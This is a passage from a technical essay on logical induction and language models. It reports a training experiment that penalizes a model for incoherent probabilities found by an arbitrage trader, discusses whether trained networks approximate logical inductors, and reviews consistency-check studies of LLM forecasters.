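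There is a good case against the original measure, though, because a median can hide incoherence on negations. A model that answers yes to everything gives a price of 1 to both phrasings of a claim, to A, B and "A and B", and to all three comparisons in a chain. These prices are all coherent, so traders can profit only from the negations. Three of the four main types then yield nothing, and the median is close to zero however large the profit on the fourth. The smallest Qwen model came close to this pattern of answers on Russian negations, where a median profit of 0.472 means that the prices of S and not-S typically added up to about 1.94 or 0.06. Andrews and Sarkar also found sure profits against all fifteen models they tested, some of them frontier models of 2026.

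The gap between phrasings averaged 30 percentage points in the smallest model and was over 50 for a quarter of the claims. It is harder to interpret because the two formats differ in language as well as wording, so part of it may come from a model's weaker Russian. Arbitr also cautions that finding a pattern after the fact that matches the theorem doesn't test it.

The trader made a large median profit on if-then statements, 0.345 to 0.5, but this probably reflects how "if" is ordinarily used. Under the stake rule, a model that accepts A and "if A then B" but rejects B loses only a third of a unit. A loss near 0.5 requires two directly conflicting judgments, such as rejecting both A and "if A then B". In formal logic at least one of these must be true, since "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Most speakers don't use "if" that way, so these results were set aside.

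Three faults in the setup also got past the check meant to catch unusable answers. In one, a Cyrillic letter that marked an answer option matched the start of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the answers, and the author had to discard the first run. In another, a template for models that reason before answering used up the first piece of the answer. In the third, answers in the numbered-choice format hardly correlated with those in the other two formats. Bets across formats exposed all three faults, so the trader was at least useful for checking the measurements.

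### Coherent and wrong

The first training experiment used the smallest Qwen model and LoRA, a technique that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The control runs trained the model only to answer factual questions. The other runs used the same material and added a penalty equal to the best level-2 trader's profit on negations and pairs of phrasings. A formula gives the best bet at this level, so the trader needed no training.

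A second experiment added a calibration term, explained below. The table shows the results of both experiments. "Facts" is accuracy on factual questions kept out of training, and "chains" is accuracy on questions that require combining several comparisons.

| Training | Runs | Negation (median profit) | Two phrasings (mean profit) | Facts | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | about 0.10 | 55% | 72–73% |
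| First experiment: facts only | 4 | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86% | 95% |
| First experiment: facts and trader | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Second experiment: facts only | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Second experiment: facts, trader and calibration | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

In the first experiment, the trader's profit on negations almost disappeared. Its profit across phrasings fell by more than the required factor of two, but the results of the two groups overlapped, so the experiment did not meet this criterion. It also failed the accuracy condition, because accuracy on facts dropped by about seven points.

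The averages combine good and bad results from runs that differed only in their random seed. One of the four runs with a trader worked as intended, scoring 86% on facts and 97.5% on chains. Two others collapsed, and their answers to chain questions were no better than guesses.

The author found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model priced everything at 0.5. In the other, it gave extreme prices that were consistent with each other but no longer had much to do with the truth. The trader can't profit in either case. At 0.5, the prices of S and not-S add up to 1 and the two phrasings have the same price. Andrews had warned in general terms that a coherent system's probabilities could still be arbitrary and that the penalty should not be an objective on its own.

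### Adding a calibration term

The second experiment penalized the squared difference between a statement's price and its truth value (1 or 0) for every statement in the bets whose truth the author knew. Fictional statements were exempt, because 0.5 is a reasonable price for them. This calibration term had a weight of 0.5 and the trader's profit a weight of 0.3. Pricing a true statement at 0.5 now added 0.125 to the loss, while pricing S at 0.7 and not-S at 0.5 added only 0.03 through the trader's profit. In both groups, the author also saved each model every 200 steps and kept the version with the best combination of accuracy and coherence on separate test material.

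The results met all the registered criteria, one of them narrowly. That one required at least eight of the ten runs to avoid collapse, and exactly eight did. One of the other two runs missed the threshold on chain questions by one point.

After training, the sum of the prices of S and not-S typically differed from 1 by 0.003. The average gap between the two phrasings, which is the inconsistency that the next-word theorem is about, fell from about 23 percentage points to about 8.

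The ladder theorem guarantees nothing about triples for a model trained only on pairs. The first experiment showed no clear gain on "and" statements, where the trader's profit was 0.070 against the untrained model and 0.069 after training. The second experiment showed an improvement on chains of comparisons in all ten runs. The trader's average profit was 0.0036 against the untrained model, 0.020 after training on facts alone, and 0.0015 after training with the trader and calibration term. This improvement is compatible with the theorem, which doesn't rule out a benefit. The result also suggests that ordinary training on facts can make a model less coherent in areas the training doesn't cover.

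The author fixed the thresholds before each run but kept them in a private project folder, so no outside registry can confirm the dates. Nobody has peer-reviewed the work, and only language models acting as referees critiqued its earlier drafts.

### Separating the trader from the calibration term

To test whether the calibration term could have produced these gains without any trader, the author repeated the second experiment with the trader's weight set to zero.

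Calibration alone did not reduce the mean profit across phrasings, which at 0.137 was about the same as the 0.116 in the control runs. It fell to 0.041 only when the trader took part in training.

On negations, calibration alone cut the median profit from 0.282 to 0.118, and adding the trader cut it to 0.0015. Calibration accounts for more than half of the absolute drop, though the trader's reduction was larger as a ratio (a factor of about 80, compared with 2.4). Calibration reduces the profit because it pulls the probability of S towards its truth value and the probability of not-S towards the opposite value, which pushes their sum towards 1.

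Incoherent answers can also be repaired without training, by moving each set of answers to the nearest coherent prices. For example, prices of 0.7 for S and 0.5 for not-S would become 0.6 and 0.4, which turns an undecided answer on not-S into a no. On 412 statements, this raised accuracy for negation pairs from 52.7% to 61.2% but lowered it for pairs of phrasings from 50.0% to 46.8%. Forcing two phrasings to agree can make a correct answer wrong.

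### A trader that has to find its bets

In free text, no formula lists the available bets, so a trader would have to find them. The author tested a first step towards this by replacing the formula with a small neural network that divided its budget among eight candidate bets, four genuine and four decoys. A decoy might pair a sentence with the negation of an unrelated one, so that every combination of truth values is possible and no bet on the pair is safe. The network's inputs included the prices and some surface features, such as negation words and the overlap between the two sentences, but not which bets were genuine.

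The trader learned to put 75% of its budget on genuine bets, up from about half. The language model trained against it did as well as the one trained against the exact trader. Profit against the model was 0.000 on negations and 0.041 across phrasings, and its accuracy on facts was 84%. Its accuracy on chain questions, which had no registered threshold, was only 73.5%, about the same as the untrained model's.

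This is considerably easier than finding bets in ordinary prose. Half the candidates were good, and because the sentences were built from templates, word overlap and a negation marker provide most of the information the network needs.

### Larger and different models

With the same settings, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed three of the four criteria. Profit on negations fell from 0.118 to 0.000, but profit across phrasings fell only from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of the required factor of two. One of the four runs fell to 51% on facts, and another narrowly missed the stability threshold. Training on facts alone also had trouble, with the selection rule choosing the untrained model over every later version in two of the four control runs.

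A follow-up suggests that the settings caused the collapse. The author lowered the trader's weight to 0.15 in two runs and raised the calibration weight to 0.8 in two others, and none of the four collapsed. With only four runs and no registered thresholds, the follow-up establishes little more than that a stable setting may exist.

The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a different family. Over six runs per group, profit across phrasings fell from 0.125 to 0.061, and accuracy on facts rose from 78% to 82%. The median profit on negations rounded to zero, but this overstates the repair, because the mean was still 0.076, down from 0.221. Since no pair can yield more than 0.5, the mean would be the same if 15% of the pairs had the worst possible prices and the rest had perfect ones.

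The Phi model also allowed a test of whether training had only taught a response to one phrase. On a Russian phrase for negation that never appeared in training, the profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 in the control runs and almost exactly zero on the familiar phrase. Most of the effect carried over, but the test used only one new phrase, in sentences otherwise like those in training.

### Coherence through overconfidence

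The larger Qwen models had looked nearly perfect on the first measurement. To see why, the author scored how far each answer was from 50-50, from 0 for undecided to 1 for certain. On every type of statement, nine in ten of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers scored at least 0.70, which corresponds to a probability above about 95% or below about 5%. The 3-billion-parameter model was similar. SmolLM3 was much more confident about real things than about fictional ones, as it should be, so high confidence on every type of statement may be a trait of the Qwen family rather than an effect of model size.

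A model that is certain of everything can be perfectly coherent. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is sure all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Low trader profit therefore can't distinguish careful probabilities from consistent dogmatism. Arbitr describes a coherent flat-earther, from whom no logical bet can make money, and accepts that knowledge has to come from the calibration term.

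The full design would let a model output a range instead of a single price. If a conclusion rests on ten steps and each is 95% certain, the conclusion's probability could be as low as 50%, so without further evidence the range should run from 50% to 100%. Additional bets would penalize a model for outputting a narrow range without evidence. All the experiments used single prices, so this protection is untested.

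### Bets without a future

Arbitr's trader resembles some of the traders in the original theory. *Logical Induction* includes one that compares the price of a sentence with that of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. This is the same bet as the one across two phrasings, in different notation. But Arbitr settles each bet immediately, against a fixed list of possible truth values. It has no deductive process to rule out possibilities as proofs arrive, and its trader can't buy a sentence and sell it later at a better price.

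In the original theory, traders can exploit dogmatic prices because they trade over time. If the price of a sentence that the axioms don't settle kept falling towards zero, a trader could exploit the market by spending a total of $1 on more and more shares, as Diffractor's trader does with ever cheaper sentences. A logical inductor therefore has to keep the price of such a sentence away from zero and, by the same argument, away from 1. Arbitr's trader sees only one day's prices and can't exploit a price of zero as long as the negation costs $1.

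Arbitr is stricter than logical induction in one respect, because it penalizes every incoherent pair as soon as it appears, whereas a logical inductor may have incoherent prices on any finite number of days. But a penalty only adjusts the model's weights slightly, so Arbitr does not limit the traders' total winnings as the original algorithm does. The evidence for Arbitr is the average profit that remained on test statements after 1,000 training steps.

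## Whether trained neural predictors approximate logical inductors

Arbitr had to add a trader to a language model's training to make the model's prices more coherent. A more ambitious claim is that ordinary training already has most of the trader's effect, so a network that learns only to predict ends up behaving roughly like a logical inductor.

The claim that trained neural predictors approximate logical inductors is mostly stated as an intuition. In one forum discussion, a commenter who had studied logical induction expected practical systems to come close enough to meeting the criterion that many of the theory's results would carry over. The commenter added that online learning theory, which studies algorithms that predict, see the outcome and adjust, would suggest much the same, but didn't define "close enough" or specify a class of traders.

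In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius makes a related suggestion, "with a lot of hand waving", that training a large network by gradient descent amounts to a "cheap bargain bin approximation" of Solomonoff induction. Gradient descent is the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters slightly to reduce its error. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method that predicts a sequence by averaging over all the programs that could have produced it, giving more weight to shorter ones. But it deals with missing data and assumes unlimited computing time, whereas logical induction deals with claims that already follow from the axioms but are hard to prove.

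Neither statement is precise enough to test, so the argument that follows is a reconstruction.

### Patterns, regret and profit

A large network can represent a wide range of efficiently computable patterns, and training strengthens the ones that improve its predictions. Similarly, in a logical induction market, traders with useful patterns gain money and traders with useless ones lose it. A network contains no visible traders, but it would not need them to meet the logical induction criterion. By Wentworth's theorem, any prices that meet the criterion are also the prices of some market, whatever algorithm computes them.

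A language model can also judge a mathematical claim before it has worked through a proof. When asked whether a long number is prime, it can give a probability immediately, and that probability may reflect patterns such as the rule that a number ending in 5 is divisible by 5. A logical inductor does the same when its prices predict what the deductive process will later prove.

Part of the resemblance between language models and logical inductors is exact. Language models are trained on logarithmic loss, which is −ln p when the model gives probability p to the correct outcome. A market maker could pay a trader who moves a sentence's price from p to q by the same measure, with ln(q/p) dollars if the sentence is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it is false. For example, if the model's price is 0.6 and a rival predictor moves it to 0.8, the rival gains 29 cents if the sentence is true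 and loses 69 cents if it is false. In both cases, the rival's profit equals the model's loss minus the rival's loss. Over many sentences, the rival's total profit is therefore the model's regret against that rival, so any upper limit on the regret also limits the profit.

Gensyn's company blog post *Prediction Markets are Learning Algorithms* describes a broader result that Chen and Vaughan proved, that each market maker in a standard class corresponds to an online learning algorithm. If the market maker can lose only a limited amount, the algorithm's regret over T rounds grows no faster than the square root of T. One of these market makers, which uses a quadratic scoring rule, corresponds to online gradient descent.

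A regret of order √T is too large for this result to strongly support the claim, because the logical induction criterion is about totals, and total regret of this order has no upper limit. With two experts and losses between 0 and 1, a standard bound is √(T ln 2/2), or about 59 after 10,000 rounds and 589 after a million. The average per round falls from 0.0059 to 0.0006, which is good enough for most forecasting, although the total keeps growing.

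Methods that keep a separate weight for every expert can do better than gradient descent, which keeps only one set of network weights. For such a mixture, Perdomo and Recht's bound on logarithmic loss limits total regret to a fixed amount, however long the game lasts. The mixture also retains some weight on a pattern that stopped helping long ago and can return to it, whereas gradient descent may lose that pattern.

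The limit on the market maker's loss also applies to each event separately. Under the logarithmic rule above, the market maker can lose up to 69 cents on a sentence it first prices at 0.5, so a thousand unrelated sentences could cost it $693. To keep its losses bounded over an endless list of sentences, it has to learn from the early ones how to price the later ones. Networks generalize this way to some extent, but the correspondence between markets and learning algorithms doesn't show that they do it well enough to keep the losses bounded.

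The gradient descent in this correspondence adjusts the prices themselves, and the loss is a convex function of them, so every local minimum is a global one. In a neural network, gradient descent adjusts weights that affect prices through many layers, so the usual regret bounds don't apply. Even where they do apply, they compare the learner with a fixed setting of its own parameters, while a trader may run a different program.

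### Frozen weights and checkpoints

Because a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, the finished model gives only one list of prices. Diffractor's trader exploits any fixed list, so no finished model can meet the logical induction criterion, however accurate it is.

The natural candidate for a logical inductor is therefore a series of checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. But even an endless training run would fail to produce a logical inductor if the network stayed the same size. A computer stores each weight with limited precision, so a network of fixed size has finitely many possible settings and can produce only finitely many price lists.

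If such a series met the criterion, the price of every sentence would converge. If two different lists both recurred forever, the price of any sentence on which they differed would never settle, so the network would have to use a single list from some day on. Changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether a series meets the criterion, so that list repeated every day would also meet it, which contradicts Diffractor's result.

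One could instead keep the weights fixed and put the growing list of proved sentences into the model's prompt. The prices then respond to new proofs, but prompts have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them and the same argument applies. The claim can be strictly true only of an idealized series in which the network, or the maximum prompt length, grows without limit.

### Traders that can run the network

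Suppose developers keep enlarging the network, save one checkpoint a day, and use a total computing time over the first n days that grows as a fixed power of n. A polynomial-time trader can then repeat all of the training, including the random numbers if it has the seed, and compute the day's prices before it trades.

This trader can exploit the series with one kind of sentence: "The checkpoint for day n prices this sentence below 50 cents." Formal arithmetic can express such sentences by a standard construction. The trader buys a share if the price is below 50 cents, which makes the sentence true, and otherwise sells one, since the sentence is then false. It gains at least 50 cents once the sentence is proved or disproved. It waits until then to bet again, so it never has more than 50 cents at risk. The continuity rule doesn't prevent this, because the trader has already computed the price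 and submits a fixed order.

Oesterheld and colleagues used a similar argument to show that their agent must run longer than the hypotheses it tests. Such arguments don't apply to the published logical induction algorithm because it takes far longer to run than any polynomial-time trader, so these traders can't work out its prices in advance.

So no feasible training process can produce a predictor that is secure against all efficient traders, whatever future work proves about gradient descent. A network could at best be an inductor for traders with much less computing power than it has. Even a class of fast, simple traders could enforce coherence between the prices of a sentence and its negation, for example, and make the prices reflect many statistical patterns. But anyone who claims that a network is an inductor in this sense has to specify the class of traders, because the results that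 carry over depend on that class.

### What ordinary training doesn't score

Ordinary loss scores each statement separately, while a trader can bet on several at once. Training on ordinary loss still puts some pressure on a model to make its probabilities for a statement and its negation agree, provided that it scores both against the truth. Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to both S and not-S. Its combined logarithmic loss is about 1.427 whichever of them is true, compared with about 1.386 if it gave each 0.5. The incoherence therefore adds about 0.041 to the loss in either case.

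That pressure is weak, and training on ordinary text may not supply it. Text seldom contains both a claim and its negation, each reliably labeled, and Arbitr's theorem shows that even the best possible next-word predictor can assign different probabilities to two phrasings of the same claim. Low regret against a list of fixed predictors wouldn't be enough either, because a trader that compares the prices of S and not-S reacts to the model's own output. The model would also have to do well against predictors that start from its answers and correct them.

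Computing the loss also requires an answer to compare with the prediction. An unsettled conjecture adds nothing to the loss unless the training text treats one answer as correct. A logical induction market gets feedback from its own later prices as well as from proofs, because traders can resell their shares before a proof arrives. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems provides feedback from an answer key or a proof checker, but it too usually rewards each problem separately.

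Training data also differs from a deductive process, which adds proved sentences day by day and never withdraws one. Training text is usually shuffled, so a model may train on text about a proof before text that describes the question as open. The text also contains false claims and failed proofs. A checkpoint from halfway through training therefore doesn't correspond to a day on which half of the theorems had proofs.

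Even if trained neural networks did approximate logical inductors, that would leave much of the networks' success unexplained. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* lists as drawbacks that the properties of logical inductors hold only in the limit or with poor convergence bounds, and that it is unclear whether inductors make good use of old evidence. A network that gives useful answers after a few months of training therefore does something that the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee.

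### Ten consistency checks

These arguments do not show how far existing models are from behaving like logical inductors. Researchers have measured one part of this gap, the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against a model's forecasts.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir (who also proposed the market in games) and colleagues asked a model logically related questions about public events, each one separately. They treated its forecasts as prices set by the logarithmic market maker described above and calculated the largest guaranteed profit a trader could make.

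For example, suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to S and 0.6 to not-S. A trader's best trade moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If S is true, the trader loses 10.7 cents on S and gains 11.7 cents on not-S. If S is false, the trader gains 9.6 cents on S and loses 8.6 cents on not-S. The trader profits by about one cent either way, and Paleka and colleagues counted a group of forecasts as a failure if the guaranteed profit was at least that large.

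This measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Prices of 0.89 for S and 0.01 for not-S also have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, but they yield 5.7 cents. Arbitr's measure, profit per unit staked, is 0.05 in both cases.

Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and generated a larger set from news articles. All the questions concerned events after the tested models' training data ended. A language model used them to build groups of related questions, such as A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", and a second check removed groups with faulty logic. Most models answered 5,000 groups, 500 for each of ten consistency rules.

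The table shows seven of the ten rules. The failure rates are for o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI. The last two columns give the correlation between a forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score, which is the average squared error of its forecasts. They cover only the forecasters that did no worse than random guessing. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

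| Rule | Failures, platform questions | Failures, news questions | Correlation with error, platforms | Correlation with error, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and not-S add up to 1 | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two phrasings have the same price | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, A costs no more than B | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| A plus B equals "A and B" plus "A or B" | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
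| "A and B" lies within the limits that A and B set | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The failures are common even for the simplest rule. The correlations are more encouraging, because they suggest that a model's consistency can help predict its accuracy before anyone knows the outcomes. Over all ten rules, the correlation was 0.62 on platform questions and 0.49 on news questions. General ability explains part of this correlation, since better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent. Error rates on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, correlated with the same forecasting scores at 0.55 and 0.38. Paleka and colleagues also warn that they tested a limited selection of forecasters. They cite earlier work by Raj and colleagues, who found little or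 no correlation between a model's consistency across paraphrased questions and the truthfulness of its answers.

### A repair that fixed only what it checked

The most profitable trade also gives corrected prices, which are 0.45 and 0.55 in the example. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that takes a question, generates a related one, asks the underlying model about both, and returns the corrected price as its forecast.

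Averaging a model's probabilities for a claim and its paraphrase doesn't automatically make its answers consistent. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a claim, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. Averaging the first two gives about 0.55 for the claim, and averaging the last two gives about 0.65 for the paraphrase. The probabilities for the claim and its paraphrase still differ by 0.1.

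The program can apply the correction again to its own corrected forecasts. If each round needs two forecasts from the round before, four rounds take 16 queries for one answer, and the number of queries limited the experiments. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, further rounds reduced violations of the rule the program was correcting for. The program could also correct for negation and paraphrase together without undoing either correction. But violations of other rules didn't reliably fall, and the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate.

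This failure matters for the comparison with logical induction because a logical inductor has to withstand all efficient traders. The repair protects a forecaster against one or two types of trader, and the protection didn't extend to traders that use other rules. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing consistency rules at random or training an adversary to find the rules that a model breaks, which would bring the procedure closer to a market with many traders.

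### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar asked about a complete set of related events and calculated the largest guaranteed profit across all of them together, rather than checking one rule at a time.

Each model was given 60 days of a stock's returns, without the company's name, and had to forecast the next day's return. Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. The model answered each question in a separate session, so it couldn't see its other answers. The main experiment covered 100 stock-date pairs from August to December 2025.

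For example, in one set of answers, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges for the return, and 0.8167 to the event that the return would fall in either of them. A trader who buys a third of a share in each range and sells a third of a share in the combined event makes a sure profit of 0.011.

OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average profit of the fifteen models (0.0021), and Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest (0.199). By the distance theorem, at least one price in a typical set of answers from the Mistral model would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but ranking them by accuracy gave broadly the same order as ranking them by profit (the rank correlation was 0.91).

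Neither rounding nor random noise explains even the small profits against GPT-OSS-120B. Rounding to four decimal places can explain a profit of at most 0.00005, and 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. A trader could therefore learn the model's errors and bet on them again.

Further experiments with this model varied the questions and the prompt:

- **Linked events.** Adding questions about two stocks jointly raised the profit by 0.0024. When Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of questions the same and changed only how closely they were related, closer links still raised it, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.
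- **Extra information.** A table of past frequencies lowered the profit. Step-by-step forecasting instructions raised it, as did a news headline about the company.
- **Irrelevant remarks.** Most of the seven remarks that the researchers tried raised the profit, including one about having had coffee that morning. One of the largest increases came from a user who knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%.
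- **Questions asked together.** When the model answered all 14 questions in one prompt, the profit fell almost to zero.

The last result matters most for the neural claim. In a logical induction market, one calculation sets all of a day's prices. A language model queried in 14 separate sessions has to give compatible prices without seeing its answers from the other sessions, so it can be incoherent even if it knows how the events are related. Whether it resembles an inductor may therefore depend on which of its outputs count as its price list. But a single prompt can't hold every sentence, and the effect of irrelevant remarks shows that a model may not have one definite price for a sentence.

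### From a snapshot to the criterion

Both studies measure models at one moment, but the criterion concerns an infinite sequence, so no finite record can settle whether it is met. The results can still make the claim more or less plausible. Suppose a trader staked $1 a day against a series of checkpoints and always made the sure profit of $0.0021 that GPT-OSS-120B allowed. The trader would gain a dollar about every 480 days, without limit, so the series would fail the criterion. If the profit instead shrank fast enough from one checkpoint to the next to keep the total bounded, the same first measurement would be consistent with the criterion.

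The studies don't provide such a trend. The fifteen models Andrews and Sarkar studied include three successive releases from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5), but releases can differ in design and training method as well as in the amount of training. A proper test would ask one model the same questions at regular intervals during its training.

A sure profit of zero would also be weak evidence that a model approximates a logical inductor. Suppose 90% of the sentences in some family turn out to be true, and a model prices every sentence and its negation at 0.5. No Dutch book exists, but a trader that buys all the sentences gains 40 cents a share on average. The logical induction criterion also rules out lasting mistakes of this kind, which neither arbitrage measure can detect.

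Present evidence suggests that current models don't behave like an inductor that has already learned the elementary rules of probability. Simple traders can find violations of these rules, and in at least one model the errors repeat almost exactly. This counts against the claim that ordinary training has already removed the inconsistencies that traders would exploit, but it is much weaker evidence about what a longer series of larger networks would do.

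### An experiment on mathematical sentences

The closest comparable experiments concern Solomonoff induction. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind ran randomly chosen programs and trained a transformer to predict their output. The trained transformer predicted sequences from simpler sources well. The one-week project *llm in context learning as approximating solomonoff* tested GPT-2 models, which were trained only on text, on 10,000 binary sequences from such programs. They did far better than simple statistical predictors and only slightly worse than a transformer trained for the task, although that transformer had trained for 52,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for DeepMind's. Larger GPT-2 models weren't consistently better, and the author was unsure whether the models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else.

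In those sequences, the next bit is always revealed, and no bit is the negation of another. A test of logical induction needs sentences that constrain one another and stay unsettled for a long time. Neither of the arbitrage studies used mathematical sentences, but much of their method would carry over to such a test.

The experiment would start with a deductive process that outputs theorems in an order the researchers control. They could invent a small axiom system, so that no training text already contains the answers, and have a program output its theorems in order of proof length. They would train a network only on the theorems released so far, save a checkpoint, have it assign probabilities to sentences that the program will later prove or disprove, and then release the next batch. The network should grow as the process continues. A second axiom system with different regularities would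 show whether the training procedure learns from whatever proofs it receives or only suits one set of axioms.

The researchers would also need to choose a list of traders in advance, all much faster than the network. One trader could compare each sentence with its negation, and another could track how often sentences of a given form turn out to be true. A third could buy sentences whose prices have recently dropped and resell them later. For each trader, the program would record the most and the least that its holdings could be worth in any plausible world, which is feasible if the sentences come in small groups. It would be evidence against the claim if a trader's possible gains rose steadily from checkpoint to checkpoint while its possible losses stayed small.

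Testing calibration requires separate questions. The digits of π are convenient because a claim such as "this digit is a 7" should get a probability of about 0.10 if the network cannot predict the digit. The digits would have to come from positions far beyond those in the training text. With 1,000 such claims, chance alone moves the observed frequency by up to about two percentage points in 95% of samples. Detecting an error of one point would take about 3,500 claims.

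Researchers can test a network on questions that a slow computation is certain to answer by a known date, such as whether a given program halts within a trillion steps. They could then score every probability the network assigned, including those for the hardest questions, and measure how long before the answer arrived the network's probabilities had moved towards it. Famous open conjectures are much less suitable because there are few of them, most may stay open for decades, and those that mathematicians settle first are probably not typical of the rest, which would bias the scores.
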